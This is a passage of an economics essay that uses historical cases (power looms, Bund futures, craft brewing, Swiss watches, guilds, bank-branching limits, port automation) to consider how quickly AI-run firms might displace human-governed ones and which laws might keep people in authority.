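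AT&T's monopoly could explain part of the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that it explains much, because regulators let AT&T charge more when it invested in equipment. They also note that the change took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. But the state owned those services, so they aren't evidence of how quickly a company with strong rivals would have moved.

### German bond futures and a market that tipped

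Trading in futures on ten-year German government bonds, known as Bunds, moved from the trading floor to computers much faster. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Traders at the London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) shouted orders across a trading floor. In 1990 a group of German banks founded a rival exchange in Frankfurt, later called Eurex, where computers matched orders.

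Pirrong (2005) follows the contest between Eurex and London's LIFFE in *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market*. Eurex had 24% of Bund futures trading by 1993, about 35% at the start of 1997 and 40% that December. In January 1998 it gained 17 percentage points and overtook LIFFE. It had more than 95% by July and more than 99.9% by October. Newspapers at the time gave somewhat different shares but reported the same collapse. According to The Independent, LIFFE's share dropped from 75% to 10% in twelve months.

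No constant *s* fits this history. Pirrong's figures for 1997 imply a value between 0.2 and 0.6, while the shares for December 1997 and July 1998 imply 5.7. The advantage grew because traders want to be where other traders are. In a busy market, a large order hardly moves the price, so every trader who leaves makes the old market slightly worse for those who stay. Pirrong estimates that a fall from 200,000 contracts a day to 120,000 barely affected how far an order moved the price, but a fall from 120,000 to 40,000 affected it a great deal.

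Eurex had spent years getting close to that point. The banks that owned it sent their own trades there, which gave other traders a reason to join, and it installed terminals in London in 1996 and in the United States in 1997. Its fees were about half of LIFFE's, but in October 1997 an order for 100 contracts still cost about $4 per contract less on LIFFE, because the order moved the price less there. In January 1998, Eurex capped its fees so that large traders paid nothing for additional contracts, and the same order became about $0.50 per contract cheaper on Eurex. Pirrong's method probably exaggerates these gaps, but he concludes that a difference of around 3% in total trading costs was enough to shift the market to Eurex.

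The gap between buying and selling prices, the usual measure of a market's health, gave almost no warning. In London it didn't widen noticeably until LIFFE's share was below 20%. On January 30, 1998, the Bank of England published *Electronic versus open outcry markets* (Breedon and Holland, 1998), which found that the variable costs of trading were similar in the two markets. The finding was reasonable, but similar costs meant that London had by then lost the advantage that had kept traders there.

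LIFFE responded to some of this quickly. When Eurex suspended its fees in September 1997, LIFFE did the same within three weeks. But it didn't answer the January price cut until March 27, 1998, and The Independent reported that its new electronic trading system wouldn't be ready until the second quarter of the following year. LIFFE still dominated the more complex contracts on short-term interest rates, for which the floor seemed better suited. The exchange survived by adopting electronic trading, as its rival had. WatersTechnology's *Liffe Connect Gets More Instruments As Liffe Moves FTSE 100, 250* describes how it later moved other contracts from the floor to its own electronic system.

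### Which case AI-run firms resemble

People ran the winning side in all three cases, so they are evidence about how fast a better method spreads, not about how fast owners would hand authority to machines.

| Old method | Course of the change | Rate per year | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-looms | 1% of looms mechanical in 1813, 32% in 1833; few hand-loom weavers left by 1862 | *s* ≈ 0.2, higher if measured by cloth | Slow improvement of the machines, falling wages |
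| Telephone operators | AT&T's first dial service in 1919, 60% in 1940, 100% in 1978 | *c* ≈ 0.05 in the 1930s | Connected tasks, small towns, little competition |
| Trading floor for Bund futures | Electronic share 24% in 1993, 40% in December 1997, over 95% in July 1998 | *s* ≈ 0.2 to 0.6, then above 5 | Traders following other traders |

AI-run firms rely on a tool that, like the power loom, keeps improving but copes badly with unusual work. Workers at human-governed competitors could accept lower pay, as the weavers did, and owners could accept lower profits. That would help against a rival whose only advantage is cost, at least until pay reached the minimum people can live on. It would not help a company that loses customers because its decisions have to wait for a person.

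An old bank that wants to use AI is more like AT&T. Much of its other work depends on how it makes loan decisions, so automating only those decisions could raise its costs, and the bank may delay for years. Unlike AT&T, it could face start-ups that never had the old system. AI might also help the bank rebuild faster, since much of the work would be software and paperwork instead of wiring and buildings.

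Feigenbaum and Gross's model also makes the claim that human authority is a handicap more precise. Authority is a shared task, because every department depends on decisions from above. If AI departments work much better under an AI manager than under a human one, *β* is large, and a company that has automated everything else faces a growing disadvantage from keeping people at the top. But *β* depends partly on design. AT&T ran manual and automatic exchanges side by side for decades, using switchboards that could connect the two. A bank could likewise invest in tools that let a small committee understand and overrule its AI quickly, which would reduce the disadvantage of keeping the committee.

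Few markets are likely to tip as Bund futures did. Borrowers gain little from choosing the lender that other borrowers use, and moving a loan takes more effort than sending an order to a different exchange. Payment networks and online marketplaces are more like the Bund market, because buyers and sellers want to use the ones that others use. Displacement could also speed up in other markets if customers let AI agents choose their suppliers, since the agents might switch over a 3% price difference that most people would ignore.

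At the pace LIFFE lost the Bund market in early 1998, a new competitor would go from 10% of a market to 90% in about nine months. LIFFE's new trading system was still about a year away when its share collapsed.

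## Markets in which older kinds of organization survived or recovered

London's floor traders never regained the Bund market, but some older kinds of organization have survived competition from cheaper or technically better rivals, or have recovered after experts expected them to fail. Breweries, watchmakers, bookshops and family farms did so for reasons that had little to do with speed, and only some of those reasons would help against rivals run by AI.

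### How large firms leave room for small ones

Glenn Carroll proposed the theory of resource partitioning in 1985, after studying local newspapers. It starts from a market in which most customers have similar tastes and a minority want something unusual. Large producers have lower costs, so generalists, firms that try to please many kinds of customer, compete for the center of the market, and the smaller ones close. Each had appealed to a slightly different mix of people, and the remaining generalists don't win all of those customers because the ones with unusual tastes cost too much to serve. Specialists can then survive by serving the customers left over.

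Suppose five large brewers serve 90,000 of a region's 100,000 drinkers. Three close, and the other two find it worthwhile to serve only 40,000 each. The market is now more concentrated, but the number of drinkers available to specialists has doubled from 10,000 to 20,000. The theory predicts that as concentration rises, more specialists will start up and fewer will fail. Carroll and Swaminathan (2000), in *Why the microbrewery movement*, tested this on the founding and exit of American brewers and reported strong support for the theory.

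The United States had 3,286 breweries in 1870, the highest count in a table by the historian Martin Stack. Prohibition stopped legal brewing from 1920 to 1933, and brewers then competed on scale for decades. Between 1947 and 2001, the number of traditional lager brewers fell from 421 to 24, and by the end the four largest held 94% of the market for domestic beer. Small brewers began to multiply during the same period. George (2002), in an account for Stanford's business school, gives 43 brewing firms in 1983 and more than 1,400 breweries by mid-2000. By 2025 there were 9,724, according to the Brewers Association's *National Beer Stats*, almost three times as many as in 1870.

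Small brewers' share of the market is much smaller than these numbers suggest. Craft breweries, which the association defines as small and independent, make up 98.5% of American breweries but sell only 13.4% of the beer. Their share of retail beer spending is higher, at 24.8% ($28 billion of $113 billion), because craft beer sells for about twice as much as the same amount of other beer. About three-quarters of craft breweries are brewpubs or taprooms, which sell much of their beer where they make it, so their customers are partly paying for an evening out.

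The craft beer revival has also stopped growing. Craft sales fell 4% by volume in 2025, though total beer production and imports fell 5.7%. The Brewer Magazine's *Brewpub Models See Least Negative Impact* counts 300 openings and 481 closures that year. New School Beer's *2026 Midyear Report on the State of the Craft Beer Industry* reports an estimated further 4% drop in volume for the first half of 2026.

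Resource partitioning depends on large firms finding unusual customers too expensive to serve, and AI could remove that expense. A small bank might survive by lending to fishing boat owners because big banks don't think it's worth training anyone to value a boat. An AI-run lender would have to teach its AI to value boats only once, and could then teach it to value vineyards and dental practices. If cost were all that kept generalists out of these niches, AI-run generalists could fill them.

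### Drinkers who cared about ownership

In brewing, cost was one obstacle for the major firms, and customers' dislike of mass producers was another. When the majors saw specialty beer growing, they launched their own. George reports that some of these beers were as good as the microbrews and more consistent, yet they couldn't hold back the small firms, whose customers wanted beer that stood for something besides profit. Some majors then hid their connection to their specialty labels, and the microbrewery movement tried to expose it. Carroll and Swaminathan also treat contract brewers, which rent other firms' equipment, as a less authentic version of the microbrewery.

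A later study, *Selling Out* (Frake, 2017), compared ratings from reviewers who knew that a corporation owned a craft brewer with ratings from reviewers who did not. Those who knew gave lower ratings. Knowing had no statistically significant effect on how they judged the beer's taste, smell, appearance or feel, but it lowered their view of what the beer represented.

Ali Umut Guler, Kanishka Misra and Vishal Singh studied about 40 acquisitions of regional breweries between 2006 and 2016 and found that demand in a beer's local market fell by 15% after a larger company bought the brand. According to INFORMS (2024), which published the study, the reaction was stronger when people saw the buyer as big business, and rivals that were still locally owned probably gained.

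A brewery can offset even a 15% loss of sales with a much smaller percentage cut in costs. If a beer sells for $10 and costs $8 to make and deliver, the brewery earns $2 on each sale. After losing 15% of its sales, it needs to earn $2.35 on each remaining sale to make the same profit, which it can do by cutting the cost of each beer by 4.4%. If customers disliked AI management as much as they dislike corporate ownership, a brewery would therefore still profit from converting if the AI cut costs by more than 4.4%.

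The reaction may also weaken as a product becomes popular. *Watered Down*, an analysis of more than 1.2 million online beer ratings, found that reviewers punished inauthentic producers less as the audience for craft beer grew. It attributes this to newer drinkers caring less about the old standards. The taste for authenticity also varies by place. According to George, people in Hong Kong remember home brewing for its uneven quality and poor hygiene.

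### Fewer Swiss watches, worth more

A quartz watch keeps time by the vibrations of a crystal and drifts by a few seconds a month, while a fine mechanical watch can drift by seconds a day. The Japanese company Seiko launched the first quartz wristwatch in 1969 at $1,250, about the price of a Toyota Corolla. Ten years later, its cheapest quartz watches sold for 2% or 3% of that. Works in Progress' *Watch men* (2025) reports that Swiss production fell from 96 million watches in 1974 to 45 million in 1983, more than half of the country's watch companies collapsed, and employment in the industry fell from 89,000 in 1970 to 33,000 in 1985.

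Raffaelli (2013), in *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field*, studied the recovery using 700 advertisements by Swiss watch companies, interviews, and industry records. Raffaelli divides the years from 1970 to 2008 into three periods according to what the companies were selling: precision until 1983, fashion from then until 1989, and luxury after that.

Two Swiss watch executives took opposite approaches to quartz. Jean-Claude Biver and a partner bought the dormant brand Blancpain in 1981 for 22,000 francs and advertised that it had never made a quartz watch and never would. Its sales reached almost 9 million francs in 1985 and 56 million in 1991. Nicolas Hayek merged the two largest Swiss watch groups, both technically insolvent, and moved their production into a few automated plants. In 1983 he launched the Swatch, a plastic quartz watch with 51 parts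 instead of the usual 91. By 1985, Swiss watch production was back up to 60 million.

The recovery came first from adopting the rival technology and only later from charging more for the old one. Human-governed firms could similarly use AI for their cheap products and keep people for the expensive ones.

Swiss watchmaking recovered completely in value but never in units. Raffaelli reports that the Swiss share of the world's watch exports fell from 55% to about 30% in a decade and was back at 55% by 2008. The Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports in 2025* records exports of 14.6 million watches worth 24.4 billion francs. Faurote's *Swiss Watch Industry 2026* (2026) reports that this was 43% fewer watches than in 2016, but that their total value was 34% higher. La Télé's *Les exportations horlogères suisses progressent de 9,1 % en octobre* (2026) reports that the value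 of Swiss watch exports grew by 3.4% in the first ten months of 2026.

The table compares the survivors' share of units with their share of money. The last row uses figures from HoroStat's *Swiss Watch Export Statistics (Full Digest)*.

| Survivor | Share of units | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| Craft beer among all beer sold in the US, 2025 | 13% | 25% |
| Swiss watches among all watches | 2% | almost 45% |
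| Mechanical watches among Swiss watch exports, 2025 | 36% | 86% |

Watchmakers could change what they sold because watches had always done more than tell the time. Many products have no such second use. Borrowers, for example, want money quickly and at a low rate, and few would pay an extra percentage point for terms worked out by a person.

### Bookshops that sold more than books

Independent bookshops sold the same books as Amazon, usually at higher prices. Amazon began selling books in 1995, and over the next five years the number of independent shops in the United States fell by 43%. The number kept falling until 2009, when the American Booksellers Association counted 1,651. By 2018 it counted 2,470, an increase of about 50%.

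In *Reinventing Retail* (2020), Ryan Raffaelli attributes the recovery of independent bookshops to community, curation and convening. Owners encouraged people to support the neighborhood by buying locally, staff chose and recommended the books, and the shops held readings, book clubs and children's parties. The shops were also lucky that the Borders chain closed in 2011, because its customers needed another place to browse.

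The evidence for bookshops is thinner than for beer or watches because it is based on the number of shops, not their sales. Amazon remained by far the largest bookseller, and the closure of a third of the new shops might not have affected most readers. But the case does suggest that services requiring customers to be there in person might keep a small human-run business alive alongside a far more efficient competitor.

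### Why families still run farms

Factories replaced most workshops in the 19th century, but nothing similar replaced most farms. Families still run well over 90% of American farms. In *The Nature of the Farm* (1998), the economists Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck attribute this to two features of agriculture unrelated to customers' tastes.

Seasonality and random shocks help explain why farms run by their owners have survived competition from large companies. A factory worker can repeat one task all year and become very good at it. Planting and harvesting wheat each take only a few weeks, so farm workers can't specialize as narrowly, and a large company gains less from dividing up the work. Weather, pests and disease also make it harder to judge hired workers. After a poor harvest, an owner can't easily tell whether they were careless or the rain came late. A farmer who owns the crop bears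 the cost of any carelessness, so doesn't need watching.

A rough calculation indicates how much the shocks matter. If careless work lowers the yield by a fraction *d*, and luck makes yields vary with a standard deviation *σ*, an owner needs about

(2*σ*/*d*)²

harvests to tell carelessness from bad luck. With invented values of 10% for *d* and 20% for *σ*, that is 16 harvests, or 16 years for a crop that ripens once a year. Chickens in a heated shed face far less bad luck. If *σ* is 5%, a single flock is enough, and a shed can raise several flocks a year.

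Allen and Lueck's theory implies that farming should move toward corporate organization wherever farmers manage to shield production from nature, as happened with poultry sheds and cattle feedlots. They also found support for the theory in data on more than 1,000 farms in British Columbia and Louisiana, and in the history of the bonanza farms. These enormous wheat farms on the northern Great Plains used hired managers and wage labor in the late 19th century and then broke up.

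The difficulty of supervising hired workers would protect family farms much less against AI labor. Software that drives a tractor can record everything it does, so its owner doesn't have to judge its work by the harvest. A company with 16 hired farmers on 16 farms learns after one season how good they are on average, but not which of them is careless. If the same AI runs all 16 farms, the company only needs the average, because the copies all work alike. For that average to be informative, the farms would have to be far enough apart to have different weather. The machines would also have to cope with mud, sick animals and broken fences. Seasonality would remain a handicap, since a harvester stands idle for most of the year whoever controls it, but family farms would face it too.

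Some states also protect farming families by restricting corporate ownership of farmland. A family could keep its land but let an AI decide what to plant, when to spray and whom to sell to, in which case the farm would survive by becoming AI-run.

The family farm survived as a form of organization in the United States even though most farms disappeared. The country had 6.8 million farms in 1935 and 1.9 million in 2022.

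### What people pay for human work

Beer drinkers' dislike of big business is only indirect evidence of how customers would treat AI-run firms. Several experiments have tested attitudes to machine-made goods more directly. In *Bias Against AI Art Can Enhance Perceptions of Human Creativity* (2023), Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar labeled pictures as the work of a person or of an AI. People valued the pictures less when they were labeled as AI-made, even if they said they couldn't tell human art from AI art.

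Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni (2021) found that people preferred human to robotic labor more strongly for products that expressed something about their owner, because they saw human work as more unique. This fits the examples of watches and craft beer, and suggests that buyers of cement or payroll services would care much less whether humans did the work.

It also matters whether people know who did the work. In *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* (2023), Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline had people judge advertising and campaign texts. Those who didn't know the source rated the AI's texts above those by human experts. Knowing the source narrowed the gap, mainly by raising people's opinion of the human texts, but didn't reverse it. A human-governed firm therefore has to prove to customers that humans did the work, and its rivals have a reason to make the difference hard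 to see, as the major brewers did.

Participants in most of these experiments gave ratings or valuations, and people tend to be more generous with those than with their own money. The 15% fall in local beer sales is better evidence because it reflects what people bought.

A preference for human work also doesn't necessarily protect human authority. Someone who likes to chat with a barista may not care who orders the milk, and at the café in Stockholm people make the coffee while an AI runs the business. Of the studies here, those on beer come closest to measuring a preference about who is in charge, since the recipe and the staff could stay the same after an acquisition. But customers can look up who owns a brewery, and they would have much more trouble finding out that the owner now approves whatever an AI recommends.

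### When customers have less to spend

Older kinds of organization survived where buyers valued products made by people and could pay for them, or where work was hard to monitor or standardize. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI will shrink people's share of income. That could leave buyers less able to pay for human-made products without making work any easier to monitor or standardize.

Firms that survive because their work is hard to monitor don't depend on customers' feelings, so a fall in incomes would do them little direct harm. Lower incomes might even help some human-governed firms last longer, because a family with no better job available will keep farming for very little, as hand-loom weavers kept weaving. AI is the greater threat to these firms because it is easier to monitor than hired people are.

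A taste for human-made goods is more exposed, because people need an income before they can indulge it. Let *C* be what households receive from outside the human-governed economy, as dividends, government benefits or wages from AI-run firms. They spend a share *h* of their total income *Y* on human-governed producers, and assume that these pass all of it on to people as pay and profit. Then *Y* = *C* + *hY*, which gives

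*Y* = *C*/(1 − *h*).

If people spend 20% of their income on human-made goods (*h*), every outside dollar supports $1.25 of income, and if they spend 50%, it supports $2. A strong preference for human-made goods can therefore raise total income (*Y*) well above outside income (*C*), but if *C* falls by half, *Y* also falls by half, whatever the value of *h*. People could do without outside income only if they bought nothing from AI-run firms, and those firms might be the ones selling electricity and food.

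The share *h* would probably change too. Craft beer costs about twice as much as other beer, so drinkers short of money would be tempted to switch. If *h* fell from 50% to 20% while *C* stayed the same, household income would drop by more than a third. But *h* could rise if AI made food, housing and energy much cheaper, because people would have more left over for live music, handmade furniture and small breweries, even if their incomes in dollars were lower. Which happens depends mostly on whether households keep receiving a share of what AI-run firms earn.

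The survival of these markets also depends on how evenly income is distributed. Revolution's *What We Can Learn from Morgan Stanley's Ninth Annual Swiss Watch Report* shows that watches priced above 50,000 francs, about 200,000 a year, make up 1.4% of the units Switzerland exports and 37% of their value. The industry could therefore prosper in an economy where a small class of owners had most of the money. Small brewers could not, because they need many customers with money to spend. New School Beer's *Major Revisions to the Brewers Association's 2025 Industry Production Report* (2026) puts total craft production at 22 million barrels, or 2,300 per brewery. To sell that much, the average craft brewery needs about 5,000 people who can each afford three glasses a week.

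## Laws and organized resistance against displacement

Small breweries and family farms survived mainly because of their customers and the nature of their work. Other organizations survived because their members persuaded a government, or forced employers, to restrict competitors. Such protection has lasted from a few years to several centuries. It usually weakened when customers found another way to get the cheaper product, or when its supporters lost political power.

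### Guilds and the ribbon loom

In many European towns, nobody could legally practice a craft without joining its guild, an association of master craftsmen. Ogilvie's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds* draws on 17,384 observations of guilds in 23 European societies. Entry fees averaged more than a year's income, and nearly all guilds excluded women and Jews.

Guild masters had spent years learning one technique, so a machine that replaced it threatened that investment. Ogilvie (2014) describes in *The Economics of Guilds* how governments enforced guild privileges in return for cash, loans and help with collecting taxes. Guild rules also blocked new methods unintentionally. A weaver who found a cheaper way to make cloth had little reason to use it if the guild fixed both the method and the minimum price.

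According to the Historisches Museum Basel, weavers in Basel around 1670 rebuilt a Dutch loom that wove several ribbons at once, which gave them an edge over their French competitors. In *Capital*, Karl Marx recounts that the Holy Roman Emperor banned such looms throughout Germany in 1685, that Hamburg's senate had one burned in public, and that Saxony didn't openly allow them until 1765.

Klaus Desmet, Avner Greif and Stephen Parente (2020), in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, argue that guilds could block machines only while their towns faced little competition from other towns. A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose a machine cuts the cost of a product by a fraction *g*, and bringing the product in from a town that allows the machine adds a fraction *t*. The local handmade version stays cheaper only if

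(1 − *g*)(1 + *t*) > 1, or *t* > *g*/(1 − *g*).

If the machine cuts costs by 30%, the ban protects local craftsmen as long as transport, tolls and import rules add more than 43% to the cost of goods from the next town. If they add only 10%, customers will buy from the next town instead. Desmet and colleagues fitted a full model of this kind to England and China, and it reproduced England's much earlier industrialization. A fitted model is weak evidence by itself, but Ogilvie's geographical evidence is consistent with it. By 1782, 85% of Normandy's cotton manufacturing, and all of its paper, glass and metalworking, had moved to small enclaves without guilds. In the Rhineland, entrepreneurs got around guild opposition to English textile machines by obtaining factory permits from neighboring states.

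Governments in England and the Low Countries gradually stopped enforcing guild privileges after about 1500, but competition between towns didn't end the guilds everywhere. France abolished its guilds only in 1791, after a revolution, and Austria, Spain and several German states kept theirs until the 1860s or later.

Some historians, including S. R. Epstein and Maarten Prak, defend guilds, arguing that they trained apprentices and let inventors profit from new ideas. Ogilvie replies that many successful industries passed on their skills without guilds, and that industries without them were often the first to adopt new techniques. Nobody has a single figure for what guilds cost consumers, but poor people risked prosecution to buy cheaper black-market goods, which suggests that the cost was substantial.

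### Taxes on chain stores

American shopkeepers fought a similar battle in the 1920s and 1930s against chains such as the grocer A&P, which had almost 16,000 stores by 1930. They asked state legislatures to tax each store at a rate that rose with the number of stores a company owned. *The Anti-Chain Store Movement*, a law article, describes a political argument for the tax. Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis and others held that the chains were destroying small towns and that concentrated economic power threatened democratic citizenship. Their argument is closer to the worry about gradual disempowerment than the guild masters' complaints were, because it concerns who holds power as well as who earns a living.

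The Supreme Court upheld Indiana's chain-store tax in 1931, and more than half of the states adopted one at some point. Louisiana charged up to $550 per store, depending on how many stores the chain had nationwide. For a hypothetical store with sales of $60,000 and a profit of $1,200, the top rate would take almost half the profit. But the chain could recover the tax by raising prices 0.9%, and surveys at the time generally found chain groceries several percent cheaper than those of independent shops, so even a harsh tax left much of the price gap in place.

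A tax on each store also gives a company a reason to have fewer, larger stores. A&P closed thousands of small shops and opened supermarkets. By 1950 it had fewer than 5,000 stores but much higher sales. Supermarkets were cheaper to run anyway, so the tax wasn't the main reason for the change, but it pushed the chains toward stores that were even harder for corner shops to compete with.

*Store Wars* (Ingram and Rao, 2004) traces how states adopted and repealed laws against chain stores. The chains organized across state lines, challenged the laws in court, and won over groups that had no direct stake in the dispute. In California they helped farmers sell surplus crops, and voters there rejected a chain-store tax in 1936. A&P later accepted unions in its stores, and organized labor opposed a federal tax that would have broken up the largest chains. The bill failed in 1940. By then the economy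 was recovering and the chains were growing more slowly, which made shopkeepers less desperate. The campaign's main surviving federal law, the Robinson–Patman Act of 1936, limits the discounts suppliers can give large buyers.

### Limits on bank branches

The rules on bank branches are the best-measured of these protections because each US state set its own. Kroszner and Strahan (1999), in *What Drives Deregulation?*, explain that the rules began as a way to raise money. Early states earned fees and taxes from the banks they chartered, and could charge more for a charter that came with a local monopoly. Some states allowed each bank only one office. The small banks that benefited then defended the rules for more than a century.

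Large banks used holding companies to get around the law's purpose without breaking it. A holding company could own many banks as long as it ran them separately, so a customer of one couldn't withdraw money at another. Jayaratne and Strahan (1997), in *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*, trace such arrangements back to the 1890s.

In 1970, 39 states still restricted bank branching within their borders. According to the dates in Kroszner and Strahan's study, the number of restrictive states fell from 37 at the end of 1975 to 32 at the end of 1980, which works out to a hazard rate of about 3% a year. Over the next ten years the number fell to 5, or about 19% a year. Congress removed nearly all the remaining barriers to banking across state lines in 1994.

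Kroszner and Strahan used these dates to test whether legislators deregulate to help the public or in response to lobbying. States with many small, inefficient banks acted late, as the lobbying theory predicts. If legislators had been trying to help the public, those states should have acted early, because the rules did the most harm there. States where small banks were financially weaker, or where more small firms depended on bank loans, acted earlier. The same pattern appeared in Congress in 1991, when the House of Representatives voted 210 to 208 for an amendment to allow interstate branches. A one-standard-deviation increase in small banks' share of a state's banking assets lowered the probability that a representative would vote for the amendment by about 17 percentage points.

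Technology had meanwhile made the rules less valuable to the banks they protected. Cash machines, and money market funds that customers could use by mail or telephone, gave depositors alternatives to the nearest branch. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from 9,750 in 1978 to 80,156 in 1990. Credit scoring let distant lenders judge borrowers whom previously only the local banker had known. Small banks' share of banking assets fell from 24% in 1960 to 17% in 1980, when most of the restrictions were still in force. As a protected group shrinks, it has less money and fewer members to defend its protection.

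Jayaratne and Strahan estimate that between 1978 and 1992 the average interest rate on loans would have been 11.5% if every state had restricted branching and 11.1% if every state had allowed it, a difference of $400 a year on a $100,000 loan. Loan losses would have fallen from 1.2% of loans to 0.6%, largely because better-run banks could expand and take business from worse ones that the restrictions had protected. Strahan (2002) reports in *The Real Effects of U.S. Banking Deregulation* that state economies also grew faster after states lifted the restrictions, especially through new businesses.

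Supporters of the restrictions argued that branch banking would concentrate financial power. Jayaratne and Strahan found that local markets didn't become more concentrated after deregulation, although the industry as a whole did. A lender with a local monopoly may be more willing to support a young firm, because the firm can't leave for another bank once it succeeds. But the fall in loan rates suggests most borrowers did better with more competition.

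### Train crews, cranes and farmland

Workers can also win protection directly from employers. Firemen shoveled coal on steam locomotives, and a 1937 agreement between US railroads and unions kept them on most diesel locomotives, which burn no coal. In 1963 a federal arbitration board let the railroads begin removing most firemen from freight trains, and the two sides settled the rest of the dispute in 1972.

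The current dispute is over whether freight trains need a conductor as well as an engineer. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a minimum crew of two in 2016, withdrew the proposal in 2019, and adopted a similar rule, with exceptions, in 2024. Supporters say a second person can help in emergencies and catch mistakes. Railroads reply that automatic braking systems already prevent many accidents. A conductor adds little to the cost of each shipment. If a conductor costs $600 a shift and the train carries 200 containers, the rule adds $3 per container per shift.

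Dockworkers have sometimes accepted new machines in exchange for money and sometimes resisted them. In 1960, longshoremen on the US West Coast let employers mechanize in return for $29 million, paid into a fund for the workers over five and a half years. The agreement protected the existing workers' incomes while the number of jobs fell. On the East and Gulf Coasts, dockworkers went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. The contract they ratified in February 2025, which runs until September 2030, bars fully automated equipment and lets ports introduce partly automated equipment if they also add jobs.

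A hypothetical example shows why such a clause can last. If it adds $50 to the cost of each of 10 million containers a year, the total of $500 million is worth about $11,000 to each of 45,000 dockworkers but costs each US resident only about $1.50. The dockworkers will strike to keep the clause, and hardly anyone else will notice its cost. The gain to employers from automation is also uncertain. McKinsey's *The Future of Automated Ports* (2018) found that operating costs at automated ports fell by 15% to 35%, but productivity also fell, by 7% to 15%.

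North Dakota voters banned corporations from farming in 1932, and several other Midwestern states later adopted similar restrictions. Federal courts struck down South Dakota's law in 2003 and Nebraska's in 2006 because the laws discriminated against people from other states. In 2016, about three-quarters of North Dakota voters rejected an exception for dairy and pig farms, but the legislature relaxed the rules for livestock in 2023, after supporters complained that neighboring states were attracting the industry. Consumers lose little from such a law, since they can buy milk and pork from other states. Much of the cost falls on farmers who want to raise money from outside investors.

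### Why some protections lasted longer than others

| Protection | How long it held | Cost to customers | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on ribbon looms in Saxony | 1685 to 1765 | Unknown, probably large | Producers in places without the ban |
| Chain-store taxes | Mostly adopted in the 1930s, with later repeals | About 1% of prices at most in the example above | Chains' alliances with farmers and unions |
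| Limits on bank branches within states | From the 1930s or earlier to 1987 in the median restrictive state | About 0.4 points of loan interest | Cash machines, credit scoring, shrinking small banks |
| Firemen on diesel freight trains | 1937 to 1963 for most | Small per shipment | Federal arbitration |
| East Coast port automation clause | Current contract ends in 2030 | Small per container | Still in force |
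| North Dakota's ban on corporate farming | Since 1932, with exceptions | Very small | Livestock farms in neighboring states |

Competition between jurisdictions explains the guild enclaves and North Dakota's livestock exception well, but it explains the chain-store taxes poorly, because few people would cross a state line to buy groceries. Banks are an intermediate case, because most depositors stayed where they were but new technology let distant competitors reach them.

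Concentrated gains help explain why nearly all of these protections existed, since each guild master, small banker and dockworker had far more at stake than any one customer. But the chains and large banks also had a lot at stake, so the balance between the two sides matters more than the size of the protected group's gains, and that balance can change. Kroszner and Strahan's study is the strongest evidence for this explanation because it compares dozens of states under similar laws.

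The cost gap alone is a poor predictor of how long a rule will last. The ribbon loom probably saved more labor than any other method in the table, yet Saxony's ban lasted 80 years. A large gap gives customers and rivals a strong reason to get round a rule, but they also need a way to do it. A rule can also survive because the gap is small and few people bother to fight it. These are only six cases, mostly famous ones, so they can't establish how much each explanation contributes.

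A local ban on AI-run firms protects less when those firms can easily serve customers from somewhere else. An AI-run translation company could move abroad and sell to the same customers the next day, so *t* in the guild formula would be close to zero and the ban would protect almost nobody. A lender needs a license and courts that will enforce its contracts, so a state could keep *t* high for lending. Hospitals, law firms and insurers are in a similar position.

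None of these protections was designed to keep people in authority. A limit on branches shields a small bank from a large one whether people or an AI runs the small bank. A rule requiring a conductor on a train can be met while software controls the throttle. Rules written for older conflicts might therefore save many organizations from AI-run rivals without stopping those organizations from becoming AI-run.

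### Who may run a company

Company law already reserves some positions for people. *How to Count AIs* points out that Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. Britain requires at least one human director. An AI therefore can't sit on the board of a Delaware corporation, but the directors can delegate most of the work and rely in good faith on what others report to them. A board that approves whatever an AI recommends would still satisfy Delaware's rule.

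Other legal forms leave more room for software to make decisions. Delaware lets the owners of a limited liability company largely decide how to manage it. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that a person could set up such a company, write an agreement binding it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no members. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this. Wyoming and Tennessee have gone further than Delaware by recognizing decentralized autonomous organizations, whose members can govern them through software.

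Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager.

A good argument for such laws is that they are easy to pass now, while few AI-run firms exist to lobby against them, and that they keep a person or an ordinary company responsible for harm. An AI without property rights also can't become its own owner. But banning an AI from holding an official title does little to stop it from doing the job, because an owner can appoint a person to sign whatever the AI proposes, much as holding companies kept their banks separate only on paper.

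A stronger rule would require a person to make certain decisions. The European Union's data protection law already gives people a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by machines. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The ruling makes it harder for lenders to avoid the law by having an employee confirm every score.

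Human review may add little to the cost of a loan. If a loan officer costs $60 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each application, review adds $15. By comparison, the limits on bank branches cost the borrower of a $50,000 loan about $200 a year and still lasted for decades. The delay may matter more than the cost to a business that needs money the same day. The lender also has an incentive to let the review become a formality. At ten seconds each, one employee could approve all 40,000 monthly applications in about 110 hours. An inspector would have to check whether reviewers ever disagree with the AI, and whether they can explain why.

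### A corporate form for AI agents

*How to Count AIs* argues for letting AI systems run companies openly. It starts from the problem that if a swarm of AI agents from several developers breaks into a network and some are later deleted, a court may be unable to determine which agent did it or who was responsible. Under the proposal, every binding action by one of these AI-run companies, called A-corps, would need a digital certificate that identifies the company and, through it, the human owners.

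A public registry could also list what each agent may do, such as sign contracts worth up to $10,000 in one market until a certain date. A bank or supplier would check the registry before dealing with the agent, just as a shop checks whether a credit card is valid. The proposal would eventually require AI agents that take significant public actions to belong to an A-corp, and the businesses that deal with them to check the registry. According to the proposal, voluntary registration would fail because some businesses would prefer not to know whom they were dealing with.

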